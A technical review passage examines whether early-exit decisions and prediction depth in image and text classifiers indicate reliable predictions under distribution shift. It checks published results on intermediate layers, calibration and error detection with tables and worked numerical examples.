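The ideal rule makes early exits look more promising than they are, because it counts an image as correct if any of seven predictions is correct, which doesn't help a user who cannot tell which one is right. Seven independent random guesses among ten classes would include the right one 52 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁷).

Mehra and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing their networks with random ones that had the same number of exits. The trained networks did better, and many images were correct at several exits, so luck does not fully explain the result. But random guessing is a weak baseline. If a network's predictions alternated between cat and dog from one exit to the next, at least one exit would almost certainly be correct, but that would not show that the early layers could identify the animal.

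The ideal rule also gained 15 points for ResNet56 on clean CIFAR-100 images, nearly as much as the 18 points it gained on corrupted ones. Most of its advantage therefore does not depend on a shift, so the gain on corrupted images is not evidence that early layers are especially robust.

Adding exits can only raise the accuracy of the ideal rule, but it can lower the accuracy of a usable one, because each additional exit is another chance to stop too soon. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) studied ResNets on ordinary test images and found that, as the threshold was relaxed, accuracy fell more with exits at every block than with exits at every sixth block.

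A similar caution applies to *When Less Compute Is More* (2026), which tests early exits in networks that detect outliers in data tables. Choosing the best layer for each dataset with hindsight improved detection by 4.7 to 7.3 per cent over the last layer, and by 13.2 to 20.9 per cent when outliers contaminated the networks' reference examples. Choosing one layer per dataset allows far less freedom than choosing one per input, but it still requires knowing the correct labels in advance.

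### Drawings and other domains

Kubaty and colleagues tested a larger change than blur or noise. They trained a ResNet34 with exits on the photographs in DomainNet, an image collection with the same classes in six styles, and tested it on all six. The table gives the accuracies with computation limited to 75 per cent of the full amount.

| Test images | Accuracy | Stopping AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error after temperature scaling |
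|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.9% | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Clip art | 36.0% | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Paintings | 33.7% | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Sketches | 22.5% | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Infographics | 14.4% | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Quick drawings | 2.4% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The stopping AUROC measures how well an exit's confidence separates images where stopping is the right decision from those where it is not. Kubaty and colleagues count stopping as right if the current prediction is correct, or if neither this exit nor any later one would be correct, since continuing would then only waste computation. The stopping AUROC fell from 0.81 on photographs to between 0.55 and 0.62 on the other styles. Because the measure also counts stopping as right on images that no remaining exit would classify correctly, this drop alone does not show that early confidence became much less reliable.

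An invented example shows that stopping AUROC can fall sharply even when an exit still detects errors perfectly. Suppose an exit classifies 60 of 100 photographs correctly, a later exit would correct 20 more, and no later exit would correct the other 20. Suppose also that the exit gives high confidence to all its right answers and the same low confidence to all its wrong ones, so it detects errors perfectly. Stopping is right for the 60 correct images and the 20 that no later exit would correct, so the stopping AUROC is 60/80 + ½ × 20/80 = 0.875. Now suppose the exit classifies 20 of 100 drawings correctly, a later exit would correct 20 more, and no later exit would correct the other 60. With confidence assigned in the same way, the stopping AUROC is 20/80 + ½ × 60/80 = 0.625.

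A fall as large as the one on DomainNet can therefore happen without making errors harder to detect. The results show that confidence became a poor guide to when to stop, but not whether it still separated right answers from wrong ones.

Temperature scaling, fitted on photographs, reduced calibration error on photographs but increased it on all five other styles. The paper's text reports a decrease on unseen domains, but its own figures show an increase. The unscaled network was probably underconfident on photographs, so the fall in accuracy on drawings happened to bring accuracy closer to confidence.

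Kubaty and colleagues also trained a small additional network to predict whether stopping is right. It beat temperature scaling in 10 of 15 comparisons on the unfamiliar styles, but by at most about 1 point of accuracy.

### Noisy captions and confident text classifiers

Stopping too soon under shift is clearer in image captioning. In *Beyond Greedy Exits*, Bajpai and Hanawal (2025) took a captioning model trained on clean photographs and tested it on photographs with increasing amounts of noise. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures similarity to human-written captions. From the lowest noise level to the highest, the full model's score fell from 142.5 to 128.6. The score of JEI-DNN, an early-exit method, fell much further, from 128.9 to 93.9, while its speed rose from 1.58 to 1.74 times that of the full model.

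All five early-exit methods in the comparison ran faster as the images got worse, so they did less computation even though the task was harder. Bajpai and Hanawal's method adjusts its threshold during use and multiplies confidence by a learned estimate of how reliable that confidence is. It lost 14.2 points, about as many as the full model, so a better exit rule can avoid most of the extra loss from exiting early.

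Khazem (2026) argues the opposite in *SAFE-KD*, claiming that corruption lowers confidence on CIFAR-10 images, so thresholds chosen on clean images send corrupted ones to deeper, more robust layers. In an ordinary multi-exit network, the mean corruption error was 35.4 at the first exit and 22.1 at the last, so going deeper would help. But these figures do not show how many corrupted images still exited early, or how many of those were misclassified. Even if average confidence falls, the images that pass the threshold can include a larger share of errors. Khazem's method also limits the error rate among images that exit early, but this guarantee holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

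The same risk arises when a small model's confidence determines whether an image goes to a larger model. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) treats this decision as a separate point of failure because corruption can distort that confidence.

Confident early mistakes also occur without any shift. Bajpai and Hanawal tested BERT-large, a language model with 24 layers, on judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. At the fourth layer, the wrong label had a probability above 0.7 for about 12 per cent of the examples. The full model was wrong on 8 per cent of its test examples. If both figures apply to the same examples, the later layers corrected at least a third of those confident early mistakes.

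### From exits to prediction depth

Those corrected mistakes show why a wrong answer at an early exit is not evidence against early resolution. An answer that is wrong with high confidence at layer 4 but right at layer 24 must have changed after layer 4, so its stabilization depth is greater than 4.

This holds for every underthinking error. The rule stops at a wrong class, and by definition a later exit returns the right one, so the prediction changes after the stopping point. The stabilization depth, measured over the exits, therefore cannot be lower than the first correct exit. For Photo A, for example, the rule stops at exit 2, but the prediction stabilizes at exit 4. Overthinking errors also involve a change of class, so none of them can stabilize at the first exit, and Photo B stabilizes at exit 3.

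Errors in which every exit predicts the same wrong class would count most heavily against early resolution. No exit classifies these images correctly, so they are outside O and count as neither underthinking nor overthinking. The accuracy of the ideal rule still gives an upper limit on their number, because that rule fails only when every exit is wrong. In the tests of Mehra and colleagues, this happened on about 4 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images and about 20 per cent of corrupted ones. The predictions for some of these images may have changed from one wrong class to another between exits, which would give them a higher depth.

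Two other findings from Mehra and colleagues have opposite implications for whether low prediction depth is a sign of reliability. Predictions changed from a right class to a wrong one between exits more often on corrupted images. If the wrong class lasts to the end, these errors resolve late, and a low depth would still be a good sign. But corrupted images also often had neighbours from one wrong class in the early layers. If that class lasts to the end, the prediction is wrong and has a low depth. They did not report how often each of these happens.

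Accuracy at each exit is not a substitute for accuracy at each prediction depth. *CalexNet* (2025) points out that later exits receive only the inputs that earlier exits did not accept. A late exit may therefore have low accuracy because it receives the difficult images, and changing the threshold changes which images those are. Joint training also teaches the early layers to classify, which ordinary training does not do directly.

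The early-exit measure most similar to prediction depth is the confusion score of Kaya and colleagues. It runs the whole network, then adds up the differences between the final probabilities and those at each exit:

confusion(x) = Σ_i Σ_c |p_final(c) − p_i(c)|.

Here p_i(c) is the probability of class c at exit i. The score is low if the exits give nearly the same probabilities as the last layer. Unlike prediction depth, it also rises when the predicted class stays the same but the confidence grows slowly.

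On ordinary TinyImageNet images, VGG16 made 4,135 errors. Only 228 had a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction, whereas 980 had a higher final confidence. This suggests that the middle layers can help detect errors, but the comparison may favour the confusion score. Confidence cannot exceed 1 and averaged 0.93 on correct predictions, so most correct predictions were probably above the average, making it a lenient cut-off. Comparing the AUROC of both scores would avoid this problem, and testing on corrupted images would show whether the advantage holds under distribution shift.

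## Which layers to trust when they disagree under shift

When a prediction resolves late, at least one earlier layer predicted a different class from the final layer. On unshifted images, the final layer's answer is usually the better choice, because accuracy tends to rise with depth. On shifted images, several studies have found middle layers that are more accurate than the last one, which suggests trusting the earlier answer instead.

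Overall accuracy shows which of two layers is right more often when they disagree. Where they agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference comes from the other images:

accuracy(middle) − accuracy(final) = share where only the middle is right − share where only the final is right.

If a middle layer is right on 75 per cent of images and the last layer on 70 per cent, the images that only the middle layer gets right outnumber those that only the last layer gets right by 5 per cent of the total. The two accuracies do not show which images are in either group.

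### Classifiers on a frozen network

Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, froze trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to each layer's activations. They compared the best of these with a linear classifier refitted to the penultimate layer, just before the class scores. Earlier work had suggested that refitting only this last classifier was enough to handle many shifts.

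Uselis and Oh trained the classifiers on labelled shifted images (target data) in one version of the experiment and only on the network's original training images in the other. Even in the second version, they used labelled shifted images to choose the layer and the training settings, so a user without such labels could not choose them the same way.

The tests covered several kinds of shift. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour predicts its label in training but not in testing. Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiCelebA contain groups that are rare in training, such as an unusual pairing of hair colour and gender, and the score for these three is accuracy on the worst-performing group. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C add corruptions to the images. The table shows how many percentage points the best earlier layer gains over the penultimate one, mostly for ResNets.

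| Test data | Gain without target data | Gain with plentiful target data |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| CelebA | 26.0 | 1.1 |
| MultiCelebA | 25.2 | 3.2 to 6.3 |
| Colored MNIST | about 7 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 2 to 5 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 3 | 1.6 |

(The paper reports two comparisons for MultiCelebA, and the range of 2 to 5 covers several network designs.)

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the advantage nearly vanished once the classifiers were trained on plenty of target data. The penultimate layer therefore still held the information needed for the rare groups, but a classifier fitted to the original data did not use it well. On Colored MNIST, the advantage grew with more target data, which suggests that the penultimate layer had lost some information about the digits.

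The gains were smaller elsewhere. With plentiful target data, vision transformers gained 1.1 points on Colored MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10-C, and lost 0.2 on CIFAR-100-C. Without target data, the gains on four altered versions of ImageNet ranged from 0.34 to about 2 points. Uselis and Oh used the test images to choose the layer for those four, so gains as small as 0.34 could come from choosing a layer that scored best by chance.

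The best layers were also fairly late. The ResNets had eight layers, and the seventh did better than the eighth on all three datasets with rare groups. On CelebA without target data, the fifth did well, reaching 80.6 per cent accuracy on the worst group. On CIFAR-10-C with target data, the sixth reached 75.3 per cent and the eighth 69.9. The sixth layer has eight times as many activations as the eighth, which might have given its classifier an advantage. But when Uselis and Oh reduced both to 512 numbers, the sixth still reached 74.6 per cent, compared with 69.9 for the eighth.

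On unshifted data, accuracy generally rose towards the last layers. A user who preferred the sixth layer's answer would therefore lose accuracy on unshifted inputs. The best layer also varied between datasets, even under the same type of corruption.

### How far each layer moves

Uselis and Oh suggest that middle layers do better because a shift disturbs their activations less. For each group of images, they measured

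sensitivity = |1 − D(training, test) / D(training, training)|,

where D is the average squared distance between the activations of two sets of images at one layer. If training images lie 10 apart on average and test images lie 15 from them, the sensitivity is 0.5. It is 0 if the test images are no farther from the training images than those are from one another.

For the rare groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, sensitivity was highest at the penultimate layer and much lower in the middle of the network. This difference was smaller for common groups. On corrupted CIFAR images, middle layers were again less sensitive, and layers with larger changes in their activations tended to have lower accuracy.

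The results for rare groups probably reflect memorisation as much as shift. A change in group frequencies doesn't change the images within each group. But if the late layers have memorised the few training examples from a rare group, those examples will sit close together and new ones will fall farther away, which would raise the sensitivity. Uselis and Oh also mention memorisation as a possible reason for the penultimate layer's poor accuracy.

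Low sensitivity doesn't make a layer useful either. A layer that produced random numbers whatever the picture would have a sensitivity near 0, but no classifier could learn anything from it. Very early layers can fail because they have not yet extracted the relevant features. In the language-model tests of *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, probes on early and final layers lost much of their performance under shift, while those on middle layers lost less.

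### Stronger shifts and larger models

The advantage of middle layers seems to grow with the strength of the shift. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) used clean CIFAR-10 images to train linear classifiers at many points inside 15 pretrained vision transformers, then tested them on five types of corruption. As the corruption became more severe, the best point outperformed the final layer's output by more and was earlier in the network.

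These gains are upper limits because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best point by its test accuracy. The final layer was among the candidates, so the gain could never be negative. They also searched among the components within each layer. Across all their image datasets, changing only the layer recovered just about 32 per cent of the gain from choosing both the layer and the component.

Models with more pretraining tended to gain less from using an earlier layer. Under speckle noise, the best layer added 3.5 points for a vision transformer with 307 million parameters, but only 0.5 for a DINOv3 model of the same size that was pretrained on far more images. The models also differed in training method and data quality, so the amount of pretraining may not be the cause. If it is, results from small CIFAR networks overstate how much a user of a large modern model would gain from an earlier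 layer.

*Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that the final layers of an ImageNet-trained vision transformer did worse on datasets that differed more from ImageNet. The researchers could fit new classifiers to each dataset, so this is a different problem from a shift that occurs unexpectedly while a model is in use. When Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the new data, accuracy again rose steadily towards the last layers.

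### Chest X-ray models that separate images late

A study of chest X-rays seems to favour late layers. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, tried to predict which of 44 models would work best on X-rays from other hospitals, using only images from the original NIH collection. Their score compares how much a model's output changes between two X-rays of the same patient with how much it changes between patients:

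STAMP = 1 − (mean squared change, same patient) / (mean squared change, different patients).

If the output changes by 0.02 on average for the same patient and by 0.10 between patients, the score is 0.8. Across the 44 models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.855 with performance on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese chest X-ray dataset.

Mahbub and Biswas also computed the score at intermediate layers for 35 models. Models whose score rose more between the middle and the penultimate layer tended to do better on the Vietnamese images, with a rank correlation of 0.701. The final-layer score had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.795, while scores from the early and middle layers alone were uninformative. They conclude that robust models build up the separation in late layers instead of carrying it forward from the input.

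This is compatible with Uselis and Oh's finding because they compared layers within a network, whereas Mahbub and Biswas compared different networks. For example, one network might be right on 80 per cent of shifted images at its middle layer and 78 per cent at its last, while another is right on 75 per cent at its middle layer and 65 per cent at its last. The middle layer is more accurate in both, but the first network is the better one and loses less accuracy in its late layers. A late rise in the STAMP score therefore does not show that the last layer is more accurate than the middle one on shifted images.

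The evidence is also correlational. Controlling for performance on the NIH images and for model size reduced the output score's correlation from 0.855 to 0.536, so part of the correlation reflects models that were better to begin with. The same may be true of the late rise. The score also counts two X-rays of one patient as equivalent even if the recorded diagnosis changed, so a model may score higher partly by recognising the patient's anatomy. A radiologist can't use these results to decide whether to trust an earlier layer's prediction for a particular X-ray.

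### From 25 to 98 per cent

Baldock and colleagues found a group of late-resolved images for which an earlier layer was almost always right. On 100 unshifted CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet18 was 25 per cent accurate, but the nearest-neighbour probe at layer 4 was 98 per cent accurate. They say this demonstrates that knowing in what way an image is difficult can improve predictions.

The 100 images were those that most strongly combined a high depth when held out of training with a low depth when included in it. Baldock and colleagues call such images "ambiguous unless the label is given", and ostriches are an example among the birds. When a picture of an ostrich was held out, the early probes tended to classify it as "bird", but later layers moved it to a wrong class. When the network had trained on the picture with its label, it grouped the picture with other birds from the early layers on.

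Much of the improvement probably follows from this selection. A network usually predicts the label a training image was given, so a low training depth means the early probes already returned that label. The early layers of a network that never saw the image are likely to process it similarly, so the layer-4 probe is likely to be right. A high held-out depth then selects cases where a later layer gave a different label.

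A user cannot repeat the selection for a new input, because its training depth depends on the correct label, which is unknown when the probe is needed. The user can see only that the prediction resolved late, which is also true of images that Baldock and colleagues call simply "ambiguous". For those images, the early probes had low accuracy, and later layers often predicted the correct class.

A rule that always returned the layer-4 answer for late-resolved images could therefore reduce accuracy. Suppose 100 images are like the ostriches and 400 are simply ambiguous, and that on the ambiguous ones the full network is right half the time and the layer-4 probe a quarter of the time (both rates are invented). The full network gets 25 + 200 = 225 images right, and the rule gets 98 + 100 = 198. Baldock and colleagues warn against concluding that a lower prediction depth is enough for good accuracy,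 and they would not expect a network with frozen late layers to generalise well.

A change of answer may be easier to judge when its direction is known. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) studied models that receive an image together with text that contradicts it. A late change moved the prediction towards the text in 85 per cent of the wrong answers, while in 89 per cent of the right answers the prediction moved towards the image or held steady. Late changes occurred in both groups, so always returning the earlier answer would also undo good corrections. The direction was informative because the image was the source to trust, and an ordinary image classifier offers no such simple contrast between sources.

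### Unfamiliar images

Middle layers can also help to recognise images from outside the training distribution, which is a different use from correcting a predicted class. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues tested this on several families of vision models in *Mysteries of the Deep* (NeurIPS 2025). They used ImageNet as the familiar data and images of plants and animals, scenes and textures as the unfamiliar data.

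A single middle layer rarely did better than the last one. Meza De la Jara and colleagues read each middle layer through the model's own final classification or projection step, much as the logit lens does, so early layers may have done worse partly because that step was meant for the last layer.

Averaging the confidence scores of several layers worked better, at least in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The confidence score is the largest softmax probability after comparing the image with a short text description of each class. Meza De la Jara and colleagues averaged this score over up to five layers, always including the last. They made a histogram of the averaged scores on familiar images for each combination of layers and chose the combination whose histogram had the lowest entropy, so they needed no unfamiliar images to choose the layers.

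In one version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, averaging across layers reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar from 42.3 to 30.7 per cent on average across datasets, with the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. The share fell from 57.3 to 25.5 per cent for textures, but rose from 37.4 to 45.6 per cent for SUN, a collection of scenes. In a larger CLIP model, the average share barely changed, from 37.2 to 37.1 per cent. Averaging across layers also made little difference in ordinary supervised vision transformers, which are closer to the classifiers in most work on prediction depth.

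Meza De la Jara and colleagues' explanation is that CLIP's layers have different activations but tend to agree on the class, so averaging them combines different information without mixing contradictory predictions. In supervised transformers, by contrast, the early layers spread their probability almost evenly over the classes and so had little to contribute.

These results cannot show which layer to believe when two layers name different classes, because the unfamiliar images belonged to none of the model's classes and both answers would be wrong. A middle layer could help detect an unusual texture without classifying a blurred dog any better. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise notes that the value of middle layers may depend on whether the shift brings new classes or changes the appearance of known ones.

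### A better layer and an early decision

Even if middle layers withstand a shift better than the last layer, it does not follow that predictions that settle there are more reliable. The first claim compares the accuracy of two layers over all the images, while the second compares two groups of images under the final layer. An image that resolves early gets the same answer from the middle layer and the last one, so it cannot contribute to the difference between them.

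In an invented example, an eight-layer network classifies 1,000 photographs from a shifted distribution. Some answers settle by layer 2 and others between layers 3 and 6. For the rest, the prediction at layer 6 differs from the final answer.

| When the answer settles | Images | Layer 6 right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By layer 2 | 400 | 220 | 220 |
| Layers 3 to 6 | 400 | 320 | 320 |
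| After layer 6 | 200 | 110 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 650 | 600 |

Layer 6 is 65 per cent accurate, compared with 60 per cent for the final answer. But the early-resolved predictions are right only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent (380 of 600) for the others. This could happen if many of the early-resolved photographs had misleading backgrounds that led every layer to the same wrong answer. Switching to layer 6 would not correct any of those errors.

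Early resolution can also be a good sign even when the early layers are worse classifiers than the later ones. On unshifted images, Uselis and Oh found that the last layers were generally the most accurate, and Baldock and colleagues found that early-resolved predictions were more often correct.

When layer 6 and the final answer disagree, at most one of them can be right. If layer 6 is right more often across all the images, it must also be right more often when the two disagree, so the final answer is right in fewer than half of those cases. In the example, the final answer is right on 60 of the 200 disagreements, which are the last group in the table. A user who knows that layer 6 is better under the current shift therefore has good reason to doubt a prediction that disagrees with it. But finding this out requires labelled images from the new setting, and it gives no reason to prefer an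 answer that settled at layer 2 over one that settled at layer 5.

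## Whether depth adds information to final-layer confidence

On unshifted images, early-resolved predictions tend to have wide output margins, and a wide margin usually comes with a high softmax probability. Prediction depth could therefore rank errors fairly well yet add nothing to the softmax output. It adds information only if, among predictions with equal final-layer confidence, the early-resolved ones are more often correct. Several studies have made similar comparisons using scores related to depth, but mostly on unshifted images.

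### Equal confidence, different depth

The table shows 1,000 invented predictions from each of two networks. Both have the same mix of confidence and depth, and the same overall accuracy in each confidence band.

| Confidence | Depth | Predictions | Right in network A | Right in network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Early | 400 | 95% | 97% |
| High | Late | 100 | 95% | 87% |
| Medium | Early | 50 | 70% | 86% |
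| Medium | Late | 200 | 70% | 66% |
| Low | Early | 50 | 40% | 60% |
| Low | Late | 200 | 40% | 35% |
| All | Early | 500 | 87% | 92% |
| All | Late | 500 | 63% | 58% |

In network A, final-layer confidence alone detects errors with an AUROC of 0.817, and adding depth does not change it. Depth alone has an AUROC of 0.66. Early-resolved predictions are right more often than late ones (87 per cent against 63 per cent) only because more of the early ones have high confidence. Within each confidence band, accuracy is the same at both depths.

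In network B, depth predicts accuracy within every band as well as overall. Confidence alone again has an AUROC of 0.817, but ordering the predictions within each band by depth raises it to 0.839.

A plot of accuracy against depth, like the one Baldock and colleagues published, would slope downwards for both networks, so it cannot show which kind a user has. Their correlation of −0.70 between depth and the logarithm of the margin cannot show this either. It leaves about half of the variation in depth unexplained, but that half may be noise. Depth and confidence also differ for many predictions in network A, where depth adds no information to confidence.

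The condition for depth to be redundant is

P(correct | z, d) = P(correct | z),

where z is the full list of final logits and d is the depth. If this holds, no score that combines z and d can rank errors better than the best score computed from z alone.

The condition refers to all the logits, which is stricter than holding one confidence score fixed. With ten classes, the difference may be small. On CIFAR-10, Gogulapati found a rank correlation of 1.000 (rounded) between the largest softmax probability (MSP) and the entropy, so choosing one over the other made almost no difference. With a thousand classes, the logits can contain information about errors that is not in MSP, so a depth score that improves on MSP might only recover information already in the other logits.

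Under distribution shift, a developer also has to decide in advance how to combine depth with confidence, usually by fitting a rule to labelled, unshifted data. In network B, the fitted rule would rate early-resolved predictions as more reliable. If the early layers had relied on a shortcut that failed after the shift, the rule would raise the user's trust in wrong answers. Depth would still contain information about errors, but the rule would count early resolution as evidence for a prediction when it was evidence against it.

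### The precedent of perturbation consistency

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) ran this kind of test on a different score. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as a rotation of two degrees or a slight blur, and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same. They also measured how much the largest probability changed, and averaged the two measures into a consistency score. Like early resolution, a stable prediction seems trustworthy.

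Their argument for redundancy starts from the output margin γ. Let Δ be the change in the logits when the image is altered. For another class to overtake the predicted one, the gap between their logits has to shrink by at least γ. A change of a given length shrinks the gap fastest when it lowers one logit and raises the other by the same amount, so a new prediction requires

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖.

For example, if the margin γ is 2, the logits must move by at least 1.41 for the prediction to change. γ can be computed from the original logits, so the altered images can add information only if, among predictions with the same original logits, the logits tend to move by different amounts for right and wrong predictions.

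To check this, Kalita and Singh divided the images in each of 84 runs into ten groups by margin. Within each group that had enough errors, they measured how well the size of the movement separated right predictions from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.515, barely better than guessing. When they added the movement and the stability of the predicted class to a model that already used the margin, its AUROC rose by only 0.003.

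The consistency score had an AUROC of 0.819 on unaltered images across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset. That would have looked quite good on its own, but MSP reached 0.876. Like the score in network A, the consistency score predicts errors well because it mostly repeats the confidence.

The same experiments show why confidence bands must be narrow. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, confidence still varied between 0.90 and 1, and the consistency score partly tracked that variation. Its AUROC of 0.692 in this band therefore doesn't show that it added information to confidence, and the margin reached 0.773 in the same band. These figures are rough because each run had only about 15 errors in the band. A study of prediction depth that used one wide band for all confident predictions could also mistake differences in confidence for information added by depth.

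The mathematics for altered copies of an image does not apply to depth, which comes from the activations of earlier layers. But depth has to meet the same requirement that, among images with the same final logits, right and wrong predictions take different routes through the layers. In language models, *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* reports that certain and uncertain outputs follow largely similar routes.

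### When the input itself is corrupted

Results were more mixed on corrupted images. Kalita and Singh tested 14 networks on a version of CIFAR-10-C with 19 corruptions at five strengths. Across all corruptions, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.835 for MSP. But on the four noise corruptions, the consistency score scored 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin.

Noise also made the networks the most overconfident, with average confidence 0.38 above accuracy. Across the 19 corruptions, adding the consistency measures to confidence tended to help more when the networks were more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88). This suggests that a second score helps most where softmax confidence is most misleading, so prediction depth might help there too.

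Whether a user could get that benefit depends on the data available for fitting the combination. The table shows how adding the consistency measures to the confidence scores changed AUROC on noisy images.

| Labelled images used to fit the combination | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same corruption | +0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Only corruptions other than noise | +0.002 |
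| Unaltered images | +0.009 |

The benefit nearly vanished unless the developer had labelled examples of noise. For blur, a combination fitted on the other families of corruption reduced the AUROC by 0.046. A depth score could fail in the same way, showing a large gain when the combination is fitted on the shifted data for a test but no gain in actual use.

Consistency helped with noise because blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A score based on the blurred copy alone had an AUROC of 0.878 on noisy images, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Prediction depth uses only the activations of the noisy image, with no step comparable to blurring, so this result gives little reason to expect the same gain from depth.

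Changes in class frequency caused another problem. When Kalita and Singh kept only 2 per cent of the bird and cat images in training, the network recognised those two classes 9 per cent of the time, yet its predictions for them stayed the same under 82 per cent of the alterations. The network had learned to consistently favour the common classes. Early resolution could mislead in a similar way, because a rare class has few training examples that could be an image's nearest neighbours. This is an extrapolation, as Kalita and Singh did not measure depth.

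### LogitDynamics

LogitDynamics, which Beigelman and Freiman published in April 2026, is the method that comes closest to testing depth together with confidence. It predicts the errors of ViT-Large, a vision transformer with 24 blocks of layers. They froze the network and trained a linear head on each of the last L blocks to predict the true class. They tried values of L from 1 to 24.

An image thus receives L sets of logits from the heads and one from the network's own classifier. In each set, LogitDynamics records the logits of the network's final predicted class and its K strongest competitors, where K is at most 10. It adds seven features that describe how stable the leading classes are, then uses a linear classifier to estimate whether the prediction is wrong.

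One of these features, commitment depth, applies the usual rule for stabilization depth to L + 1 positions, which are the L heads followed by the network's final prediction. If five heads predict cat, dog, cat, dog and dog, and the network's final prediction is dog, the last change occurs between positions 3 and 4, so commitment occurs at position 4 of 6.

The other features describe the same sequence. The switch rate is the share of steps at which the leading class changes, here 3 out of 5, or 0.6. Three more features are the number of different leading classes (2 here), how often the most common one leads (4 out of 6 positions), and the entropy of the leading classes. Of the last two, one measures how much the top K classes overlap from one position to the next, giving more weight to the more probable classes, and the other counts how many classes ever enter the top K.

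Commitment depth covers only the last L blocks. With L = 5, for example, an image whose answer settled in the second block gets the same value as one whose answer settled in the twentieth. For any L below 24, commitment depth can identify late decisions but cannot rank all the early ones.

### Its results on three datasets

Beigelman and Freiman compared LogitDynamics with scores from the final layer. The table gives the AUCPR for detecting errors on unshifted images; higher is better. "Top-K logits" is a linear classifier trained to predict errors from the final layer's largest logits.

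| Dataset | Entropy | Margin | Top-K logits | LogitDynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5766 | 0.5471 | 0.6098 | 0.6458 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3967 | 0.4197 | 0.4164 | 0.4430 |
| Places365 | 0.7038 | 0.6728 | 0.7283 | 0.7232 |

LogitDynamics did best on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but slightly worse than top-K logits on Places365. On CIFAR-100, its gain over the second-best method, the margin, was 0.0233. The paper gives this gain as 0.0266, which is the difference from top-K logits.

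Top-K logits is a fairer baseline than entropy because, like LogitDynamics, it learns from labelled errors. On ImageNet, LogitDynamics beat entropy by 0.069, but top-K logits beat it by 0.033 without using any earlier layer. About half of the apparent benefit of using earlier layers therefore came from making better use of the network's output.

The remaining 0.036 on ImageNet is good evidence that the earlier layers contain some information about errors that the largest final logits lack. The CIFAR-100 result is weaker evidence because the test set, 15 per cent of 10,000 images, contained only about 100 errors at an error rate of 6.91 per cent. The table gives no margin of error, and ranking a few mistakes differently could noticeably change a gain of 0.02.

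Access to earlier layers was not enough to make a good detector. On ImageNet, a linear classifier trained on the activations of a middle layer had an AUCPR of 0.5420, and ACT-ViT, a more complex method that learns from the activations of many layers together, had 0.5390. Both did worse than plain entropy on ImageNet and much worse on the other two datasets. LogitDynamics probably did better because its heads first turn the activations into evidence for particular classes.

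### What the instability features contributed

Beigelman and Freiman tested the contribution of the seven instability features by removing them and keeping the logits from every layer. When they trained and tested the error predictor on the same dataset, including the features lowered AUCPR by 0.0107 on average. The advantage on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 therefore seems to come mainly from the strength of the evidence at each layer, not from how early or steadily the network chose its answer.

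Including the features raised AUCPR by an average of 0.0155 when the error predictor was transferred from one dataset to another. Beigelman and Freiman suggest that the features capture the stability of the competition between classes, which may be more robust to a shift than the logits. The gain is small, but it is in the direction that supporters of early resolution would expect.

The experiment removed all seven features together, so neither figure measures the effect of commitment depth alone. The gain across datasets could come from another feature, such as the overlap of the top K classes, while commitment depth adds nothing or even does harm. The features also share much of the same information. For example, a prediction that commits at the first position has a switch rate of zero, so a study of depth would have to compare depth with the switch rate as well as with confidence.

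The test across datasets also differs from the situation of a user whose images have changed. In one case, Beigelman and Freiman trained the error predictor on ImageNet and applied it to Places365, but they first fitted new heads on labelled Places365 images and standardised the features with Places365 averages. Although the task was new to the error predictor, the heads had already been trained on the same kind of images.

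The experiment differs from the situation of someone whose camera has fogged up. Their classifier, heads and error predictor were all trained on clear images, and they have no labelled foggy images to train new heads on. Fog could distort the heads' predictions, and therefore the commitment depth, in ways the experiment could not reveal.

A simpler explanation for the gain across datasets may be that the instability features keep the same scale. The size of a typical logit can depend on the classifier and on the number of classes, which was 100 in one dataset and 1,000 in another, while a switch rate of 0.6 means the same thing in both. If this is why the instability features transferred better, they would have less of an advantage when the classifier stays the same and only its inputs change. An experiment with ImageNet-C could test this by keeping every component fixed and comparing the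 error predictor with and without commitment depth at each strength of corruption.

### Scores that count neighbours

Researchers began combining nearest neighbours from several layers before anyone defined prediction depth. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, found the 75 training images closest to a new image at every layer and counted those that contradict a candidate class j:

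α(x, j) = Σ over layers (number of neighbours whose label is not j).

The method then compares this count, α(x, j), with the counts for several hundred held-out images, each calculated using the image's true label. The support for class j is the share of held-out images whose count is at least α(x, j). The method predicts the class with the most support, and that support is the prediction's credibility. For example, in a network with four layers, an image has 300 neighbours. If 60 of them have labels other than "dog", and 150 of 750 held-out images have counts of 60 or more, the support for "dog" is 0.2.

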